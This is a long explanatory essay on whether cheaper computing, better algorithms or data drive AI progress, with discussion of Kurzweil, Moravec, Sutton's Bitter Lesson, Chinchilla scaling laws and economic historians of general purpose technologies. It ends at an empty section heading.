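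Kurzweil has answered such criticism several times. According to AI Impacts' outline in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued in 2011 that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that brain research would have to accelerate massively to provide that software by 2045. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book, and replied that critics confuse one technology with the longer trend. Engineers did stop shrinking vacuum tubes, but the approaching limit led them to put more effort into transistors. Kurzweil also compared inventions, which critics say nobody can predict, to the molecules of a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves quite regularly.

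The vacuum-tube example shows that a trend can outlast a technology, but not that a successor must arrive on time, since four changes of technology are a small sample and people notice them only because they succeeded. Gas molecules are also a poor comparison, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from that of its molecules, whereas Kurzweil infers the regularity of invention from the curve that he wants it to explain. Evidence since 2001 has supported his trend better than his mechanism. Price-performance kept growing quickly, but the record-holder of 2023 was still a silicon integrated circuit.

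### Computing as a general purpose technology

Crooked Timber raises an objection unrelated to the curve. As computing becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, but their total spending on it rises only slowly. In 2005 the part of the economy that depended mainly on information technology was still small. This objection leads to the economists' view that a technology's use matters more than its price.

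Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) gave this view its standard theory in *General Purpose Technologies*. They define a general purpose technology as one that is widely used, steadily improves, and makes research more productive in the industries that use it. They call this last property "innovational complementarity". For example, a cheaper chip makes it worthwhile to design a better medical scanner, and sales of scanners give the chipmaker a reason to improve the chip.

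Neither firm captures the full benefit of its work. The chipmaker cannot charge for all the inventions that its chip makes possible, and the scanner company is not paid for the chip improvements that its orders encourage. Each therefore invests less than would be best for both. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that such technologies tend to develop too little and too late. Their theory implies slow early progress in the wider economy, and they apply it to the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor.

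The theory is a weak test because it sets no numerical threshold for how widespread a technology must be or how long its effects may take. Someone who already believes that a technology is important can therefore always say that its effects need more time to appear.

### Why electric factories took forty years

David gave the best-known historical example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), a short companion to his 1989 paper. He was answering the economist Robert Solow, who had remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David argued that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electric generators.

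Electric power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. By 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920. The reason lay in how factories worked:

- In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. Owners built upward to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to their need for power.
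- The first owners to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with one or more large motors and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work much as it was.
- The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. The shafts could go, so a factory could have one storey, a lighter frame and better lighting. Managers could put machines in the order of the work and repair one without stopping the rest.

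Such a layout usually required a new building. Owners of old factories that still made money had little reason to pull them down, and engineers and architects needed years to learn the new designs. In the 1920s, annual productivity growth in American manufacturing finally rose, to about five percentage points above its rate in the previous decade. David attributed roughly half of this acceleration, in a statistical sense, to the spread of electric motors.

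This is only one case, so it cannot be used to predict how long the delay for computers should be. The much faster fall in the price of computing would shorten the delay if price were the main obstacle. In David's account, though, the main obstacle was the need to redesign factories, which cheap power alone did not remove.

### Surges and great inventions

Carlota Perez, in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), turned the comparison into a sequence. She counts five surges of development, each lasting roughly 40 to 60 years:

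| Surge | Symbolic start |
|---|---|
| Mechanised cotton and water power | Arkwright's mill at Cromford, 1771 |
| Steam and railways | The *Rocket* locomotive, 1829 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Carnegie's Pittsburgh steelworks, 1875 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's Model T, 1908 |
| Information and telecommunications | Intel's first microprocessor, 1971 |

Each surge begins with an installation period, when investors pour money into the new industries, often until a bubble bursts. After a crisis and a change in institutions, the deployment period begins. The rest of the economy then adopts the technology, and more people share in the gains.

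Perez dates the computing surge 27 years later than Nordhaus dates his break, but the dates do not conflict, because Nordhaus dates a change in price and Perez dates the start of widespread use. She places the electronic computers of the 1940s to 1960s in the age of oil and mass production because they were too expensive to reorganise the whole economy. Her scheme is hard to test because it has only five cases and she picked the starting events with hindsight.

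Robert Gordon argues that computing mattered less than earlier inventions. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), he compares computers and the internet with electricity, the internal combustion engine, modern chemistry, early mass communication, and running water and sanitation. Those inventions freed people from carrying water and coal, lit homes at night, replaced horses and helped cut infant deaths. Most of these changes could happen only once. He thinks computers made some clerical work much faster but changed daily life far less.

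By 2012, Gordon thought that recent digital innovation had shifted from saving labour to entertaining people. *Letters from Prometheus* quotes his description of "a succession of entertainment and communication devices" that did familiar things in smaller packages. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he asks whether readers would rather keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, or have everything invented since 2002 but lose the water and toilets. He expects almost everyone to choose the first.

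The choice is a vivid argument against smartphones but a weak one against computing, because anyone who keeps the plumbing also keeps a laptop, the web and every computer that banks, airlines and factories were using in 2002. Gordon is comparing only ten years of computing with one of the most valuable inventions of the previous century. His longer list of inventions is better evidence, although ranking such different benefits always involves some judgement.

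### The numbered revolutions

The popular names for these changes depend on how people count industrial revolutions. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener called automatic control and computing the second industrial revolution. He counted revolutions by what machines replace. Machines replaced muscle in the first and would replace routine judgement in the second.

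Writers who count steam and electricity as separate revolutions call computing the third industrial revolution. No single person introduced the phrase in this sense. The economist Jeremy Greenwood used it in 1997 for a change he dated to about 1974. Gordon uses it for computers and the internet from about 1960, though he denies that the third revolution matched the second. In *The Third Industrial Revolution* (2011), Jeremy Rifkin used the phrase instead for the combination of the internet with renewable energy. He assumes that a revolution requires both a new source of energy and a new means of communication.

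"Information revolution" has no agreed author either. Much of the idea comes from the economist Fritz Machlup, who in 1962 tried to measure the share of American output that came from producing and distributing knowledge. The label assumes that information has replaced goods as the centre of the economy. James Beniger gave it a longer history in *The Control Revolution* (1986), which treated the information revolution as a late stage of the industrial one. He argued that steam moved goods faster than people could track them, and that the telegraph, modern bureaucracy, punched cards and eventually computers all developed to restore control.

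Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, popularised the term "fourth industrial revolution" in a 2015 article and a 2016 book. German engineers and officials had launched a related slogan, "Industrie 4.0", in 2011. Schwab treats computing up to the internet as the third revolution. The fourth is the merging of digital, physical and biological technologies, which he considers distinct because of its speed, breadth and effect on whole systems. Rifkin objected that this was only the third revolution continuing. Neither man offers a measurement that would settle the question, and none of these labels is evidence for or against a break with earlier technical change.

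### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the economists' argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it will probably spread as earlier general purpose technologies did, at a pace set by people and institutions. The word does not mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

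They separate steps that discussions of AI often run together. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, individuals start to use the products, and organisations change the way they work to benefit from them. Fast progress at the first step does not guarantee fast progress at the last, which may take decades in medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in practice. According to a survey they also cite, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

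In a later essay, *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a normal technology can still have large and unpredictable effects. Their claim is about what causes those effects and how long they take.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argue that workers do not wait for their employers to reorganise, and that many doctors and programmers began using chatbots on their own. Their deeper objection is that AI may eventually do AI research. An electric motor could not design a better motor or plan the factory around it, but a sufficiently capable AI system might design a better AI system and plan how to organise work around it. The delays that David described would then be a poor guide to the pace of change from AI.

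The two sides later wrote a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", roughly a system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if companies deployed it soon. They still disagree mainly about how soon it might come and how far institutions would slow its use.

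### Two kinds of continuity

Kurzweil and the economists thus agree that computing continues technical change that began before the 1940s, but they expect very different futures because they disagree about what is continuing. Kurzweil sees a continuing acceleration, so he expects the coming decades to be unlike any before them. He predicts a "Singularity" around 2045, when people will merge with AI and multiply their intelligence millions of times. *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006) explains that the term means a point beyond which the future is hard to see, not an infinite rate of change. The economists see a continuing pattern of large inventions being adopted slowly. Most would expect AI to raise output over decades, and if Gordon's argument is right, its effect could be disappointing.

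The two forecasts differ because Kurzweil's model assumes that more computing brings proportionally more knowledge. David, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the time people need to redesign factories, hospitals and offices limits the pace of change. Cheaper computing will have less and less effect on that pace unless AI can shorten that work. If AI does shorten it, economic history may be a poor guide to future change.

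Kurzweil's record gives some reason to trust the direction of his predictions more than their dates. According to Letters from Prometheus, volunteers from LessWrong judged 42 percent of his 1999 predictions for 2009 to be true, but only 24 percent of those for 2019. Several predictions that failed in the first review had come true by the second. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes his next large test, a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that an AI will pass as human by 2029. A win would support his forecast for AI but would not show how quickly the rest of the economy will change.

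## The view that computing power drives AI progress

Many AI researchers think cheaper computing explains most of the progress in their field. Hans Moravec came to this view in the early 1970s while working on computer vision at Stanford. The laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to judge distances from pairs of images in real time, and vision is only part of what a brain does. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked ideas. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls McCarthy joking that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

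### From the retina to the brain

To answer McCarthy, Moravec needed to know how much computing power, in instructions per second, would do the work of a brain. He started from the retina, because biologists understood its job fairly well and robot vision programs did something similar. He set out the method in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and revised the numbers ten years later. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasons as follows:

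- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each signals whether one patch of the image contains an edge or a movement.
- The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections.
- A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

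The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that all brain tissue does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec had earlier scaled by the number of neurons and switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger. The choice matters a good deal. By the counts in the 1998 paper, the brain has only a thousand times as many neurons as the retina, which would give 10¹² instructions per second. (He gives the 1988 result as 10¹³.)

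He then extended the trend in computer prices to find when the machine would be affordable. The largest supercomputers would reach the necessary computing power first, but he thought nobody would devote a $20 million machine to imitating one person.

| Estimate | Method | Operations per second | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Switching operations in the brain | 10¹² | About ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
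| 1988 | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ | 2020–2030, for $10,000 |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | 2020s, for about $1,000 |

Moravec's first forecast, in the early essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, failed. He had concluded that engineers could close a millionfold gap between computers and brains within ten years, but nobody paid for the attempt. His later dates are not very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, as he thought it did in the late 1990s, an error of a factor of 100 in that estimate moves the date by less than seven years.

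Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, so the match was equally consistent with almost any larger estimate.

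His better evidence is historical. From 1960 to 1990 the power of computers grew a hundred-thousandfold, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because budgets had shrunk and laboratories used cheaper hardware to give more people a computer. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across the country. Chess programmers had enough computing power throughout, because computer companies lent them large machines for the publicity, and their programs went from playing atrociously to beating the world champion.

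In a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine the rate of AI progress. He pointed out that if the typical researcher's machine mattered most, a funder could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Computer chess comes close to that experiment, and it did progress. But chess has exact rules and rewards fast search, so vision or translation might have gained less from the same machines.

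### After the hardware arrived

Moravec's hardware forecast was accurate. The AMD graphics card that extends Kurzweil's chart to 2023 comes within about 20 percent of the speed Moravec expected $1,000 to buy. It comes that close only on highly parallel arithmetic, while he had a general-purpose machine in mind.

Memory fell much further behind than speed did. Moravec thought the ratio of memory to speed had stayed constant throughout the history of computing, at about a megabyte per MIPS, so a computer that matched the brain would have 100 million megabytes. The AMD card has about 8,000. A thousand dollars' worth of these cards would have nearly the speed he wanted but only about a three-thousandth of the memory.

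He also foresaw how developers would train AI. He expected factories to do the training on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, then copy the result into every robot. DeepMind used about 5.9 × 10²³ operations to train its language model Chinchilla in 2022. A machine with his estimate of one brain's computing power would need about 186 years to perform that many, while one a thousand times as powerful would need 68 days.

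The same figures count against the idea that hardware is enough. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²² operations in twenty years, a ninth of the number used to train Chinchilla. Yet Chinchilla was far less capable than a twenty-year-old at most things besides text. Either Moravec's estimate of the brain is too low or people learn with much less computation than current methods need. If people do learn with less, McCarthy was partly right about the missing ideas.

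### The bitter lesson

Moravec argued that AI had to wait for hardware. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws a conclusion about which methods researchers should work on while the hardware improves. Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. His essay is short and informal, but it contains an argument with four premises:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so massively more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.
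2. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, and this helps in the short term.
3. In the long run such programs stop improving, and the built-in knowledge makes it harder to use more computation.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton concludes that researchers should prefer general methods that keep improving as computation grows. He thinks two methods, search and learning, can use almost unlimited computation. Search means trying many possible sequences of moves or steps, and learning means adjusting a program from examples or experience.

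He supports premises 2 to 4 with four cases. In chess, most researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but a simpler program that looked further ahead beat Kasparov. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, early systems relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Statistical models that did more computation outperformed them, and neural networks later replaced the statistical models. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but modern networks learn what to look for from images.

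The winning systems still used some human knowledge. Moravec notes that Deep Blue had a large library of openings and endings, and that its builders had tuned its scoring of positions with grandmasters' help. Sutton mentions that vision networks still use convolution, a design in which the network looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image. People built this assumption about images into the networks. The cases therefore support a milder claim, that general assumptions last longer than detailed ones. Sutton also chose the cases himself and did not look for fields where hand-built knowledge has lasted.

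Sutton rejects the common reading of the essay that algorithms hardly matter. On Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he explained that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. The lesson is about which algorithms work best once computing is cheap, and it can't be used to estimate what share of progress came from the computing.

### Sutton on language models

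Many AI researchers cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to train ever larger language models. Sutton himself is unsure that they fit it. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that language models use massive computation, but said they also take in huge amounts of human knowledge from text that people wrote. He expects them to run out of text and lose to systems that learn from their own experience. That would make language models another case of the bitter lesson, in which a method that relies on human knowledge loses.

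Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Developers were already training such models further by trial and error, and one had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because a program can work out the consequences of its steps, whereas it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. He granted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice because researchers become attached to that knowledge.

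Sutton has kept to this view in 2026. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he again described language models as both an example and a counterexample. He proposes instead a design called OaK, in which a program sets itself problems and keeps learning while in use. He admitted that he had no large-scale example of it, because neural networks still tend to forget old skills as they learn new ones. In July he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to work on this. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the company hopes to run a trillion-parameter program on 20 watts. In the same article Sutton, who wrote the best-known essay in favour of scaling, calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient".

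Anna Rogers, who studies language processing, doubts that language can follow the pattern of games such as Go. Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that a program can generate any number of Go games but cannot make up true facts about the world. Artificial text can teach a model the form of a summary, but the facts in the summary still have to come from people. If she is right, more computation cannot fully replace more data for language, whatever the algorithm.

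### Computing power in five fields

Sutton's evidence is a set of stories. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected figures for computer chess, computer Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field they fitted a straight line:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The coefficient b is the performance gain associated with a tenfold increase in computing power. Performance in the two games was measured on the Elo rating scale, where a 242-point lead means an expected score of about 80 percent.

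| Field | Observations | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3–7 days ahead | 18–22 | 0.30–0.36°F less error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The line rises by the same amount for each multiplication of computing power, so steady improvement requires exponential growth. In chess the reason is easy to see. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10⁴ positions and looking six ahead means checking 10⁶. Every extra move of foresight costs ten times as much. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. Computing power in the five fields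 grew by between 38 and 145 percent a year, which was fast enough to keep results improving despite these costs. (The highest figure, for protein folding, comes from only five systems.)

The last column of the table does not measure how much of the progress computing caused, because algorithms also improved over the years, and a regression with computing power as its only input attributes to computing the effects of anything that rose along with it. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate implicitly includes the algorithmic changes needed to use the extra power. Their measure for chess, positions examined per second, also partly reflects software, since better code examines more positions on the same machine. They cite another study's finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level.

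A stricter test compared the changes from one observation to the next instead of the levels. The link was weaker in most fields. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of only 93 Elo points, and changes in computing power explained 3 percent of the variation. In Go, the figures were 209 points and 24 percent. For weather, only the three-day forecasts still showed a statistically significant effect. This test may be too harsh, because programmers can take years to make full use of a new machine.

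The oil result depends on one company, BP. Thompson and colleagues left out ExxonMobil and Total because they had too few data points, and Chevron because its figures looked unreliable. They estimate that drilling with the same computing power became 14 percentage points less successful each year as the easy sites ran out. BP's computing power grew by about 70 percent a year, which by their estimate should have added about 10 points, so its success rate would still have fallen by about 4 points a year. Computing power and the difficulty of drilling both rose steadily, so the regression can hardly separate their effects.

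Thompson and colleagues rely mainly on engineers' experiments as evidence of causation. The American weather agency, for example, tests whether a larger computer would help by letting a forecast run for longer than it could in normal use. The researchers behind Rosetta@home, a protein-folding project that runs on volunteers' computers, ran a similar test by giving the same method more computation. The article's text reports gains of 3 to 8 percent for a tenfold increase, but its table gives coefficients of 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than one point out of 100. If the table is correct, computation alone added far less than the 6.7 points in the comparison between systems. Most of those points would then have come from better methods, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, that also used more computation.

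### Scaling laws

Scaling laws avoid much of this problem because researchers train many models of the same general design on the same kind of text, varying only model size and the amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) gave the best-known formula and corrected Kaplan's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data.

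The first step is to count operations. A language model has N parameters, the adjustable values in its network, and learns from D tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. Training compute is therefore

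C ≈ 6 × N × D

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The second step is to measure error. During training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach that on real text because people could often have written something else.

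Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with an ideal predictor, because a writer could choose any of several reasonable words. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The fitting method gave less weight to outliers so that a few odd training runs would not distort the result.

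The third step is to divide a fixed amount of compute between size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the derivation. Replacing D with C / 6N leaves a formula with one unknown, and setting its slope to zero gives

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

At the best split of compute between model size and data, a one percent increase in size lowers the loss by as much as a one percent increase in data. When α and β are nearly equal, size and data should each grow with the square root of compute. In practice, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising the loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model costs less to run.

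### What a tenfold increase buys

Suppose a developer starts with Chinchilla's size and data and multiplies the compute by ten. Each of the two inputs grows by √10, or about 3.16. The constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give these predictions:

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.937 |
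| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0565 | 0.1182 | 1.865 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0382 | 0.0856 | 1.814 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072, or 3.7 percent, and the second by only 0.051. Each removes about 29 percent of the remaining gap above the floor of 1.69. The first increase raises the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token from 14.4 to 15.5 percent.

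The gain also depends on having more text. If the developer spends all the extra compute on a larger model and keeps the data at 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss falls by 0.045 instead of 0.072. Even an infinitely large model could not reach a loss below 1.853 with that amount of text.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication by Besiroglu and colleagues, reconstructed part of the original data, found that the published formula fitted it poorly, and estimated new constants of E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these, the same tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.053, a quarter less than with the published constants. The higher floor (E) also leaves a model like Chinchilla with about a third less room for improvement.

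The original formula was also inconsistent with the rest of Hoffmann's article. For a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, it gave an optimal model size of 40 billion parameters. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), another of Hoffmann's methods gave 73 billion on a different collection of text, and a new fit to that text gave 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens. These corrections affect the best way to use compute more than the basic pattern, since loss falls slowly and predictably as compute grows in every version.

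Forecasts for much larger models are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested whether the formula could predict the loss of models trained with a lot of compute from the results of models trained with little. The formula described the original data well when fitted to all of it, but its predictions grew worse as the gap in compute widened. All three rows of the table above assume larger models and more text than the original experiments used, so the last row in particular is only a rough guide.

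### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. Researchers knew how to train neural networks with several layers by the late 1980s, but these networks became dominant only after 2012, when researchers were training them on graphics processors. Those chips, designed for video games, happened to be good at the matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Hooker worries that chips designed specially for today's networks will make it even harder to try anything else. Capsule networks, a rival design for vision, already ran poorly on existing chips.

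One reply is that no single type of chip favoured all the methods in Sutton's examples. Search succeeded at chess on purpose-built chips, statistical speech recognition succeeded on general-purpose computers, and neural networks succeeded on graphics processors. These methods shared the ability to use more computation. Engineers also adapt hardware to methods that work, as Google did when it designed its own chips for neural networks.

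The reply does not fully answer Hooker, because nobody knows how well the neglected methods would have done with equally suitable chips. Her objection weakens the claim that neural networks are the best possible approach much more than the claim that cheap computing drove progress, since in her account hardware determines even which ideas succeed.

### Lower loss and greater ability

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but people care about what the model can do. Loss is the average prediction error over all tokens, many of which are commas, common words and the second halves of names. A model can get better at predicting these without getting better at anything useful.

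A small improvement can also have a large effect. If a task takes twenty steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task in 12 percent of attempts, and one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes it in 36 percent. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring caused much of the sharpness, and that improvement often looks smooth when models get partial credit. Neither finding lets a developer predict from the loss alone which tasks a new model will be able to do.

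Chinchilla gives some idea of how much a fall in loss improves a model's abilities. DeepMind trained it with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, Chinchilla's loss should be about 0.057 lower than Gopher's, a somewhat smaller drop than a tenfold increase in compute would bring. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent and Gopher 60, so a difference in loss that looks negligible went with a clear difference in ability. But training on more text also helps on a test of knowledge, so the same fall in loss from a larger network might have raised the score by less.

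## The view that algorithms and data matter more than hardware

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with about the same compute because DeepMind trained a smaller model on more text, not because it had faster chips. Some researchers think much of the progress in AI has come from improvements like this. In their view, hardware limits how many operations a laboratory can run, but how capable the resulting model is depends on the algorithms and data.

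### Holding performance fixed

To measure progress in algorithms, researchers choose a level of performance and estimate how much compute a developer needed to reach it in each year. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that amount. The yearly improvement is

g = (compute at the start / compute at the end)^(1 / years)

If reaching a certain score took 10²¹ operations in 2020 and 2.5 × 10²⁰ in 2022, efficiency quadrupled in two years. It doubled each year (g = 2), so the compute needed halved every 12 months.

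Much of the disagreement between estimates of algorithmic progress comes from what researchers choose to count. They can count operations, hours on a fixed machine, or dollars. A program that keeps the chip busier saves hours and dollars but no operations. Researchers can also follow the leading models or only the most economical ones. Estimates usually count gains from better training data as algorithmic progress, because few studies measure data separately.

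### Estimates from 2010 to 2024

The best-known example comes from outside AI. *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by President Obama's science advisers, describes a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. The mathematician Martin Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 in this speedup to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. But this is one problem, and people cite it because the improvement was so large.

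Katja Grace looked more broadly in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She collected published results on logic puzzles, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. In chess, each accounted for about half of the progress, though her data were noisy. Some of her examples, including the physics simulations, came from people who had picked them to show how much software had improved.

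Sherry and Thompson (2021) avoided this kind of selection in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace 113 "algorithm families", each containing all the known methods for one problem. For each method they took the formula for how the number of steps depends on the size of the problem, n. A simple way to sort a list of n items takes about n² steps, and a better one takes about n × log₂ n. The better method takes about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items, and about 33 million times fewer for a billion.

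About half the algorithm families had improved little or not at all. For problems with a million items, 30 percent of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware, and for a billion items 43 percent had. Because progress varied so much, an average is a poor guide to any particular field. The formulas also leave out constant factors, which can matter a good deal in practice.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), from OpenAI, gave the first widely cited estimate of algorithmic progress in neural networks. It compares later networks with AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. Hernandez and Brown ran public versions of these networks and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which is a halving about every 16 months.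 They calculated that Moore's law would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same period. In translation, a newer design matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

The AlexNet figure comes from one task and one accuracy level. Language models have a longer record, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), used to estimate progress from 2012 to 2023. They collected more than 200 results on two standard collections of text and fitted a scaling law with an added term for the year. In effect, the formula treats a newer model as if it were larger and had seen more text than it really had. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. (An earlier version gave 5 to 14 months, at 95 percent.)

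Later papers usually give the total gain over those years as about 22,000-fold. Over eleven full years, that is a halving about every nine months, whereas a halving every eight months would give a gain of about 90,000-fold.

### Algorithms against compute, 2012–2023

Over the same years, the compute used to train language models grew by about seven orders of magnitude. The 22,000-fold gain is 4.3 orders of magnitude, so compute accounts for about 62 percent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

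The ranking is uncertain because the published interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months. Algorithms would rank first if the halving time were shorter than about 5.7 months. At 22 months, their total gain would be only 64-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude.

People who favour algorithms can also object that compute is not the same as hardware. A doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, gives a factor of about 45 over eleven years, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. The other 5.3 orders of magnitude of growth in compute came mostly from developers buying more chips, running them for longer and choosing chips better suited to neural networks. Algorithms contributed far more than the improvement in hardware itself. This seems the fairest way to defend the claim that algorithms mattered more than hardware, but it doesn't show that they mattered more than compute, because spending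 more on chips also increases compute.

### Estimates since 2025

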